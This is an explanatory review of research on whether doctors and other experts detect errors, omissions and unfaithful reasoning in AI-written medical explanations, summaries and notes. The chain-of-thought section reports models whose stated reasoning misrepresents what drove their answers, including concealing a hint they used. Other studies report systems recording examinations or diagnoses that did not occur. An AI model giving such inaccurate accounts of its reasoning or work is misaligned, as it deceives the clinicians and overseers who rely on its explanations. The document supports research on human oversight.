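# Can domain experts catch errors in complex AI explanations?

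## What checking an AI explanation involves

In expert review of AI output, a qualified person reads what an AI system has written to catch mistakes before anyone acts on them. Hospitals, courts and regulators rely on this review, and some laws require it, including the European Union's AI Act for high-risk systems. Much of what the expert reads is an AI explanation, which is the text, highlighting or diagram that a system gives to support its answer.

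Basu and Chakraborty (2026) give a typical case in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. A 61-year-old man is ill two weeks after a cardiac catheterization, a procedure in which doctors thread a tube through an artery to the heart. In eleven steps of reasoning, an AI system cites a net-like discoloration of the skin on his feet, a sudden kidney injury and a raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. It concludes that he has cholesterol embolization syndrome, in which fragments of cholesterol break off an artery wall and block small vessels. If the laboratory report instead showed a normal eosinophil count, one of the AI's stated reasons would be false, and a doctor would have to catch the error.

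### The steps of a check

To catch it, the doctor must do five things in order:

1. Attend to the statement. The blood count is one line among eleven, and a doctor who skims down to the diagnosis never reads it.
2. Doubt it. The line is fluent and fits the diagnosis, so even a doctor who reads it may see no reason to stop.
3. Compare it with evidence. The laboratory report has to be within reach, and the doctor has to open it.
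4. Judge it wrong. A doctor who sees 2% in the report and 6% in the AI's text might still suppose that the AI used a later blood test.
5. Change the decision. The doctor may know that the line is false and leave the note, the diagnosis and the treatment as they were.

An error gets through if the doctor fails at any one of these steps. A doctor who has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the five steps, given success at the earlier ones, would stop only about 59% of errors (0.9^5).

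In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) break human oversight down in a similar way but put more weight on the overseer's surroundings. They ask whether the overseer has the right information, notices it, interprets it correctly and is able to intervene. An alert overseer still fails if the information that reveals an error arrives late or is scattered across several computer systems. A radiologist who spots a false report of bleeding in the brain also needs the authority, time and willingness to change it.

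People can fail to doubt an explanation even when their task is to find faults in it. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, experts rated AI-written explanations of radiology reports. They at first disagreed about one explanation of a trauma report, and agreed that it was inaccurate only after an audit found an omission that mattered for safety. The study attributes this to the text's professional tone, which is plausible, though a single case cannot establish it.

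The evidence is firmer that the last step can fail by itself. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds with the help of an AI system that got steadily worse. Half of them gave their own classification before they saw the AI's. Those first classifications stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, but the final ones got worse along with the AI, so some participants must have given up a correct answer.

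### Wrong answers, wrong reasons and missing facts

In the catheterization case, the diagnosis may well be correct although the blood count is false. A wrong reason and a wrong answer are separate faults that call for different responses. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes how each can mislead a reader. An AI system may give a wrong answer for a credible reason, and then nothing in the explanation reveals the mistake. It may also give a right answer for a bad reason. A reader who spots the bad reason may then reject the correct answer, and one who does not reject it still has to work out the case from scratch. Finding an error in the explanation can therefore leave the final decision no better, or make it worse.

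AI models often give flawed reasons for correct answers. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked physicians to grade the reasoning of GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, on 207 picture quizzes from a medical journal. The model chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, but 35.5% of those right answers came with a flawed rationale. Most of the flaws were in its description of the image. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, on the Spanish residency examination. Between 13% and 38% of the models' correct answers dismissed a wrong option for a clinically unsound reason, and the models' confidence did not indicate which answers had this flaw. The exact percentages are somewhat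 uncertain because another language model graded the answers against commentary published by physicians. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of the structure of models' written reasoning, similarly found that most errors in single steps played no part in deriving the final answer.

Errors also differ in whether they appear in the text. A commission error is a false statement in the text, whether the system invented it or altered a true one. Many commission errors are hallucinations, statements that neither the source material nor the facts support. An omission is something important that the text leaves out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gives an example of an altered statement, in which an AI summary of a patient's chart called a narrowed heart valve "severe" where the record had "moderate". The ten physicians in that study, who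 gave 147 sets of comments, complained of missing or confusing information more often than of hallucinations. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a similar result from a 2026 evaluation of clinical summaries by Grolleau and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 2 of 100 summaries and omissions in 25.

An omission leaves no sentence to doubt, so the reader has to know what should be there or go back to the full record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. People may even take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes clinicians who treat the absence of an alert as active reassurance.

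Automation researchers also use the terms "commission" and "omission" for mistakes by the person using the system. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a clinician makes a commission error by following wrong advice and an omission error by failing to act because the machine gave no prompt.

### The explanation and the process behind the answer

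Close reading can establish whether an explanation's statements are true, but not how the model reached its answer. A chain-of-thought explanation, which sets out reasoning step by step before the conclusion, looks like a record of that process, but it may leave out what drove the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another in producing the answer. They collect many examples of unfaithful explanations. When researchers asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying digits, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had relied partly on something closer to a lookup table. In other experiments, researchers included an answer in the question as a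 hint. Two models from early 2025 usually adopted that answer but acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time.

Medical explanations show the same gap. Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. For Claude Opus 4.6-R, it changed less than 2% of the time over 486 medical questions, compared with 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) deleted facts from the question instead. They asked six models 150 medical exam questions, had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer, and then removed those concepts one by one. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. Neither test proves that the other reasons didn't contribute to the answer, because a diagnosis with several independent reasons behind it can still be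 justified without any one of them. In the catheterization case, a good doctor might also keep the diagnosis without the blood count.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models (2026)* points out that a model's text can be complete and correct even if the reasoning in it did not cause the answer, so researchers have to intervene and see what changes. Proofreading cannot show whether an explanation is faithful in this sense. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An explanation the model made up afterwards is good enough if the reader can use it to confirm the answer, while a printout of a large model's weights would be perfectly faithful but no help. Faithfulness matters much more to someone who wants to predict how the system will behave on the next thousand patients.

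### Measuring detection

Researchers usually measure detection with planted errors, which they put into a text on purpose so that they know how many a reader could have found. In ordinary practice, nobody knows this number. The error detection rate, or hit rate (H), is the share of errors that the reader flags. The false alarm rate (F) is the share of correct items that the reader flags.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, combines the two rates into a pair of measures:

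d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the reader tells wrong statements from right ones, and a reader who flags at random scores 0. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reader wants before flagging a statement. It is positive for readers who flag little and negative for those who flag freely. Both formulas assume that the evidence for right and for wrong statements follows bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real readers.

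In an invented example, an AI explanation contains 200 statements, of which 10 are wrong. Reader A flags 6 of the wrong statements and 19 of the 190 correct ones, so H is 0.6 and F is 0.1. Since z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28, d' is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5. Of Reader A's 25 flags, 6 (24%) are right. Reader B flags 9 of the wrong statements and 95 of the correct ones.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
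|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate (H) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| False alarm rate (F) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 9% |

B is slightly worse at telling right from wrong, but has a far higher detection rate because B objects to about half of all statements. A reader who flagged every statement without reading any of them would have a detection rate of 100%. The false alarm rate is therefore also needed to judge whether a reader has any skill at finding errors and how much correct work the reader would send back.

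The distinction between d' and c also helps show how an explanation affects its reader. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)*, which uses language models as overseers, sets out two competing predictions. Long and elaborate reasoning might make errors harder to recognize, which would lower d', or it might give the overseer more reasons for suspicion, which would shift c towards rejection and raise false alarms on sound work. The detection rate alone may not show which of the two has changed.

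### Load, cost and automation bias

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. Part of it comes from the task itself. A patient with five diseases and twelve drugs is hard to think about however clearly the information is laid out. The rest, which psychologists call extraneous load, comes from the presentation, for instance when a laboratory value is three screens away from the sentence that cites it. *MDEF-AI* links high extraneous load to more uncritical acceptance of AI advice, on the grounds that it uses up the capacity people need to evaluate the advice.

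In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Ashoo (2026) describes how steeply the time and effort needed to verify a statement can rise. Checking that a cited source exists and contains the claim is straightforward. Deciding whether the AI interpreted the study correctly takes someone who understands the study's limits and knows which patients it excluded. To decide whether the overall conclusion follows and suits the patient, the physician may have to rebuild the whole argument. Fok and Weld use a maze to show when an explanation makes checking easier. Finding a way through is slow, but if the AI draws its path, anyone can trace it in seconds. Even then, a path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Fok and Weld think most medical tasks allow no such quick check.

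Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review raises the concern that fluent, confident text strengthens the bias, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

### What counts as success

People are often right to accept an AI's answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Reliance is behavior, whereas *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as psychological confidence. For example, a doctor can report little trust in a system and still follow its advice.

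Fok and Weld object that a person's grade under this definition depends on luck. Someone who is right 60% of the time and defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time has behaved sensibly, even when the system fails. They would rather ask whether the person defers when the AI can be expected to do better. Perfect reliance also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In one of their examples, an AI system is right only 10% of the time, and two people can always tell when it is. They decide the remaining cases themselves, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%, so their overall accuracy is 82% and 55%.

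Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for the combined result. Oversight might count as successful if the human and the AI together beat the AI alone, which suits a hospital that would otherwise let the system run unattended. Alternatively, it might count as successful if they do no worse than the unaided human, which suits a hospital that would otherwise not use the system. MIT Sloan's account of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two related but stricter standards. Augmentation means that the pair beats the human alone, and synergy means that it beats both the human alone and the AI alone.

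The heart-sound experiment shows that the two standards can give opposite results. When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants working with it were right only about 81% of the time, so their checking made the results worse than the AI's alone. The AI's accuracy then dropped to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In each of those blocks, participants met the first standard by doing better than the AI, but failed the second by doing worse than the unaided baseline.

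## How many errors clinicians find in machine-written text

Clinicians who check AI-written medical text miss many of its errors, often most of them. Few studies have counted both the errors in a text and the errors that readers found. In those studies, readers found between 16% and 82% of the errors. The kind of error and the evidence available to readers probably explain much of that range.

### Studies that counted missed errors

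The lowest detection rate comes from a study of junior clinicians published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. The clinicians read medical information that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had generated for simulated patient encounters. According to Ashoo, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of them found none. They did not detect a larger share when the stakes for the patient were higher, so the results give no sign that they read more closely where mistakes are dangerous.

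Ashoo does not report whether the clinicians expected errors or had a source to check against, or how often they objected to correct statements. The low rate could therefore partly reflect a reluctance to flag anything. Ashoo also cautions against applying the figure to experienced physicians.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, measured both rates among 137 doctors training as general practitioners at four Chinese hospitals. The trainees were about 26 years old on average. GPT-4o had answered 386 questions from a mock Chinese examination in general medicine. Senior practitioners graded its work and found 87 faulty items, of which 74 had a wrong answer and 13 had a right answer with a flawed explanation. The trainees then received a set in which half of the items were faulty. They had to mark each item "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain", which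 prompted them to look for errors. They worked in group sessions meant to stop them from looking anything up.

The trainees flagged a median of 26% of the faulty items and 14% of the correct ones. The paper counts accepting a correct answer as a "hit" and accepting a faulty one as a "false alarm", so it reports a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 74%. On average, the trainees judged 55% of all items correctly, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. The paper reports this 55% as its headline figure for accuracy in detecting hallucinations.

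The trainees' mean sensitivity (d') was 0.39, far below Reader A's 1.5 in the earlier example. Their criterion (c), calculated from the medians, was about 0.9, so they needed a lot of evidence before they objected. They flagged about a fifth of the items, although half were faulty. Their objections would have been less reliable in ordinary use, because GPT-4o got 81% of the full set of questions right. If a trainee read 100 of its answers and flagged wrong and right ones at the same rates as in the test, they would flag about 5 wrong answers and 11 right ones.

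Zhou and colleagues excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers", which could mean questionnaires with perfect scores or ones where trainees ticked "correct" throughout. Even if all five had perfect scores, including them would have raised the average detection rate by less than three percentage points.

Experienced doctors did only slightly better on a more familiar task. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either false statements or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13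 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, and only one physician fixed all four.

This experiment measured whether physicians corrected errors in the drafts, so a physician who noticed an error but thought it too minor to fix would count as having missed it. The summary does not mention whether the physicians knew that some drafts were faulty. Afterwards, 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% (15 physicians) agreed that they were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a faulty reply.

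The fourth study involved real patients and errors that a language model had made itself. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026, describes a randomized trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to either conventional discharge documents, which staff assembled from templates, or drafts from an open-weight language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors reviewed these drafts as part of their ordinary work, with access to the child's record. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations (27%).

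Both percentages are rough because there were so few errors. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The errors left in the final records do not seem to have been dangerous. Reviewers rated no discrepancy in any of the 117 records as seriously consequential. But a sample of 58 AI-drafted records is too small to rule out a serious error in as many as one record in 20.

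### The cardiology trial

The best evidence for expert review comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), which tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google that runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cases were 107 real patients referred to a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists, from a pool of nine, assessed each patient's test results. One had AMIE's written assessment and could question the system in a chat window, and the other worked without it. Specialists from the clinic then judged both cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

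The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. They found important content missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. Overall, they preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest ties.

The cardiologists who used AMIE reported no hallucination in 91.6% of cases and a clinically significant one in 6.5%. In one case, AMIE described an abnormal mesh of muscle in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, but the imaging report did not mention one. When the cardiologist asked about it, AMIE withdrew the finding.

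O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists overseeing AMIE identify most of its hallucinations. Their counts cannot establish this, because they include only the hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed, and the main text reports no independent search for others. The cardiologists noticed hallucinations in nine cases, which would be fewer than a third of the total if AMIE hallucinated in 30.

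The fall in errors is better evidence because it comes from blinded judgements of the final assessments. It shows that cardiologists did better with AMIE than without it. But the trial never tested AMIE alone, so it did not measure how much the cardiologists' checking added. AMIE may have reminded them of things they would have forgotten, while some of its own errors still got through. Consistent with this, the specialists praised the assisted assessments for leaving less out, but criticized some for excessive detail, diagnostic overreach and leaps in logic.

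The cardiologists also had unusually good conditions for finding errors. They could open the original scans and heart tracings, whereas AMIE had only the written reports. After every case, they filled in a form about whether the AI had hallucinated or missed anything, which must have encouraged them to look. The Chinese trainees had been told to look for errors too, but they had nothing to check the answers against.

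### Invented additions and plausible substitutions

The doctors in the children's emergency department were good at finding statements about things that hadn't happened, but poor at finding wrongly expanded abbreviations. A likely reason is that they knew what had happened during the visit. A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice a sentence about a test that nobody did. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because the reader expects a medical term at that point and finds one. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. A doctor who already knows which one the record means may not notice that the text gives the wrong one.

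The trial did not test this explanation. Alternatively, doctors may have seen some of the wrong expansions and left them alone because they were so trivial. Yesil does not break down the severity of the errors by type.

Doctors catch some errors in which a draft puts one plausible detail in place of another. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. They found electrocardiogram results attributed to an echocardiogram, an anxiety drug listed for a patient whose spouse was the one taking it, and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. The physicians had been in the room for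 the visits and typically rated the drafts about four hours later. Nobody compared the drafts with recordings, so it is unknown how many similar mistakes the physicians missed.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call could easily notice the error, but a colleague reading the record a year later would have no reason to doubt that the examination happened.

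The type of error also varies by part of the text. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports on 100 summaries that GPT-4 wrote from emergency records in San Francisco. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for the patient's care, while omissions were concentrated in the history and the physical examination. Checking the plan therefore mostly means looking for false statements, while checking the history involves looking more for missing information.

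### Omissions

Omissions are the most common fault in the notes that AI scribes write. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared each summary with a human-verified transcript. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, factual inaccuracies 8.3% and hallucinations 7.8%. The summaries left out family history, smoking habits and details of medication. Every product made errors, and the median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six across products.

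Most of these omissions were minor. Four doctors rated the severity of every error from 1 to 5. Only 5.3% of the omissions were serious, meaning they averaged 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of the hallucinations and 17.6% of the inaccuracies. But about 84% of all errors were omissions, so they still accounted for 60% of the serious ones. A doctor who checks only for false statements would therefore miss more than half of the serious errors, even if they judged every sentence correctly.

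Omissions were also common in other audits, though how common varied. Fox and colleagues cite three audits by people, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. In Kornblith's sample, 47% of the GPT-4 summaries left out relevant information, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% an inaccuracy. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) reports on a comparison of two scribes with usual documentation in outpatient clinics. Both scribes improved some measures of physician burnout but continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies.

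The design of the products may be partly responsible. Draper and colleagues found that each scribe's summaries were roughly the same length whether the consultation lasted 5 minutes or about 11, so the scribe presumably left out more of the longer consultations. However, longer summaries did not have significantly fewer errors overall, so a higher word limit might not solve the problem.

The little direct evidence on human readers does not show that omissions are harder to notice than false statements, though one would expect them to be. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors, whereas AI checkers did far worse on omissions than on false statements. Biro and colleagues planted errors in only four drafts, so their experiment could have missed a considerable difference. Omissions are also relatively easy to notice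 in a reply to a patient, because the patient's question is on the screen and an experienced physician knows what a safe answer has to include. A visit note may lack a fact that only the patient mentioned, and general medical knowledge does not help a reader notice that.

The pilot in Davis provides weak evidence that doctors overlook some omissions in visit notes. Omissions were the most common fault there too, and physicians reported them in 18% of the drafts. But they made up only 45% of the reported errors, compared with 84% when Draper and colleagues checked summaries against transcripts. Physicians who judge a draft from memory may forget the same details that the software left out. The difference could also come from how the errors were counted. The Davis survey covered information that the physician would have included, and it counted each type of error once per note. Draper and colleagues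 counted every clinical detail in the transcript that was missing from the summary.

Clinicians also leave things out of the notes they write themselves. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes, from two public collections, with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. Missing facts were the most common kind of discrepancy in the first collection. Some of these omissions are appropriate, because a useful note is shorter than the conversation. In the cardiology trial, however, specialists judged that important content was missing from more than a third of the assessments that cardiologists wrote unaided, about twice the rate for those written with AMIE's help. An AI draft can therefore introduce omissions and still lead to a more complete document than the doctor would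 have written alone.

### Conclusions that do not follow from accurate sources

An AI answer can also be wrong when every fact in it is right. In the cardiology trial, two scans of one patient gave different values for the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. AMIE, which had no access to the dates, concluded that one set of data must contain an error. A cardiologist caught the mistake by looking in the chart for information that AMIE's text did not contain. The patient had received treatment between the scans, so both values were correct. Comparing the two numbers with the scan reports would not have exposed the mistake, because both numbers matched.

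Some scribes also add diagnoses that the clinician did not propose. In the audit by Draper and colleagues, four of the seven products did this once each, in a consultation about prostate symptoms. The added diagnosis was typically benign enlargement of the prostate. This is a reasonable guess from the symptoms, but in a signed note it looks like the clinician's own conclusion.

Models often make medical claims that the evidence does not support. Ashoo describes a 2026 study of medical assessments by three OpenAI models, GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5. Evidence supported 60% to 65% of their output, depending on the model, and their hallucination rates were conservatively estimated at 34% to 37%. GPT-3.5 is years older than GPT-5, so the narrow range suggests that progress in other abilities had done little to reduce unsupported claims.

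Ashoo finds relatively little direct evidence on whether physicians can detect a faulty synthesis when each citation is accurate. Zhou and colleagues used some items that come close to this case, with wrong answers and correct explanations, but the published detection rates do not separate them from the other faults. Trials of diagnostic reasoning measure physicians' performance rather than their detection of errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians with AI training scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors, but a lower score does not show which errors they noticed.

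This kind of error is probably the hardest to catch by reading, because no single document contradicts a bad inference.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

These studies counted different things, so a combined figure for how many errors clinicians catch would mean very little.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share of items with errors | What counted as finding an error | Detection rate |
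|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Exam answers with explanations | 50% | Marking the item as incorrect | 26% |
| Biro and colleagues | Draft replies to patients | 22% | Correcting the draft before sending it | 33% |
| Children's emergency trial | Single errors in discharge documents | No fixed share | Removing or correcting the error | 82% for additions, 27% for abbreviations |

The mix of errors can greatly change the detection rate. The emergency doctors caught 24 of the 44 errors (55%), which were split equally between unsupported additions and wrong abbreviations. With the same skills, they would have caught about 76% if nine in ten errors had been unsupported additions, but only about 33% if nine in ten had been wrong abbreviations. To predict its own detection rate, a hospital has to know which kinds of errors its software makes and how common each kind is.

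Figures for how often errors occur are also hard to compare, because a rate per sentence looks much lower than a rate per summary. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences in connection with AI-written notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate 3.45%. In Kornblith's sample, 42% of summaries contained hallucinations. The two hallucination figures could describe equally reliable software, because if 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and they occur at random, a summary of 37 sentences has a 42% chance of containing at least one.

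Definitions vary as well. Grolleau and colleagues found far fewer hallucinations in clinical summaries than Kornblith reports. A different model, an easier task or a narrower definition of hallucination may explain part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues counted any wrong exam answer as a hallucination, while Draper and colleagues counted only information with no basis in the recording. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results because the designs, models, settings, outcomes and definitions differed too much.

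When a model makes its own errors, the measured detection rate also depends on how thoroughly someone else has searched the text for them. A quick search finds the obvious errors, which the doctors probably found too, so the measured rate is too high. Planted errors avoid this problem but may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a model makes by itself.

### Why edits do not measure safety

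In the children's emergency department, doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations in place. Hospitals can easily record how much of a draft a doctor changes, but those changes are not reliable evidence of careful review.

In Biro's experiment, which used drafts with planted errors, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. They missed the error in about 67% of the faulty drafts overall, so they must have edited roughly a quarter of them and left the error in. A log of edits would have recorded those replies as reviewed.

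A lack of edits is just as hard to interpret. In Davis, the physicians left unchanged 14.9% of the notes for which the vendor supplied editing data. They may have been careless, but they reported no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated, and a correct draft needs no edits. Editing habits also differ. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. The software probably did not make 36 times as many mistakes for the second physician, and some people rewrite a text until it sounds like their own.

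In that pilot, the amount of editing did not rise with the number of reported errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score for safety, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the notes with editing data. That was about four times as much as the family doctors changed, even though some of the family doctors' drafts had serious faults. The comparison is loose because the ratings and the editing data came from partly different notes.

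Editing can also make a text worse. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an experiment in South Korea in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, first without AI and then with AI drafts. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports the scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The notes that physicians wrote alone scored 4.03 for completeness, the notes they wrote with AI scored 4.23, and the unedited AI drafts scored 4.34. The physicians therefore made the drafts slightly less complete, though they may have cut material on purpose.

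A useful measure has to count the errors in the draft, the errors the doctor corrects and the new errors the doctor introduces, which together determine how many errors the final document contains. The number of changed words does not reveal any of these quantities. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the unedited drafts with the final records. This shows what the doctor changed, but an auditor also needs the patient's record or a recording of the visit to find false statements that the doctor left in.

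## How a convincing wrong explanation changes an expert's decision

A plausible reason makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Even the reason for a wrong answer may contain no false statements. In one exam question, a 68-year-old man who once had a heart attack needs a drug to improve his blood fats, and GPT-4o selects atorvastatin over fenofibrate. The explanation given is that his LDL cholesterol is above target, his triglycerides (another blood fat) are far too high, and atorvastatin lowers LDL strongly and triglycerides to some extent. The laboratory values in the explanation all match the case, so a doctor who checks them will find no error and must still decide whether lowering the triglycerides should have taken priority.

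*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this question as an example and measures how such explanations affect a medical decision.

### The experiment with 257 medical students

The participants were 257 fourth- to sixth-year students at a medical school in Wuhan, China. Each answered 15 prescribing questions with five drugs to choose from. For each question, students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs by how likely each was to be correct, saw GPT-4o's advice, and then divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded accurate probabilities and made it best for students to report theirs honestly. A card draw decided whether a student saw the advice alone or with an explanation. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the 817 questions in the bank, while the students got 61.7% right on a short test without help.

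The students made 3,855 decisions in all. Accuracy in this experiment means the average probability that they finally put on the correct drug.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations therefore added 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong. The abstract of an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives 4.3 and 4.6, but that draft's results table has the same figures as the later version.

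Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised average accuracy by 3.3 points. With effects of this size, explanations would help on average as long as the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. That calculation weights all errors equally, but the cases an AI gets wrong may also be the dangerous ones.

The wrong advice did more damage than the explanation attached to it. In the earlier draft by Khanna and colleagues, students who ranked the right drug first before seeing the AI's wrong recommendation initially put about 80% on that drug. Wrong advice alone lowered this to 35.7%, and wrong advice with an explanation lowered it to 21.3%. About three-quarters of the larger fall would have happened without any explanation.

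Half of the students saw the advice as percentages, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate, and the other half saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages made the explanations more harmful, because explaining wrong advice led to a drop of 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 points without. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference between the two drops is about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, students who saw explained percentages also put more probability on the right drug (11.6%) than students who saw a single explained recommendation (7.3%).

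Khanna and colleagues considered a policy of showing explanations only when the AI's confidence passed a threshold. This would not have helped the experts much, because GPT-4o was right in 74.4% of the cases above that threshold, barely more than its 73.4% overall.

### Crediting the AI with too much accuracy

Khanna and colleagues compare the students with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Let p be the probability that a student first gives to the drug the AI recommends, and let μ be the AI's accuracy. If the AI's mistakes fall evenly on the other four drugs, the student's new probability for the recommended drug should be:

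pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4)

A student who has no idea and gives each drug 20% should end up at μ, about 73%. If the student instead ends up at 90%, they have treated the AI as if it were right 90% of the time. Khanna and colleagues ran the formula backwards in this way to work out how accurate the students took the AI to be.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Credited accuracy when the AI was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
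| Credited accuracy when the AI was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The 88.2% figure is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy, which the paper rounds to 73%. Explanations account for only about 4 of those points, since students also overrated advice that came without an explanation.

The formula assumes that the students knew how accurate the AI was and that the AI was equally reliable on every question. But some questions are easier for both people and AI systems. A student who recognized an easy question would have been right to expect the AI to be more than 73% accurate on it, which may explain part of the excess when the AI was right.

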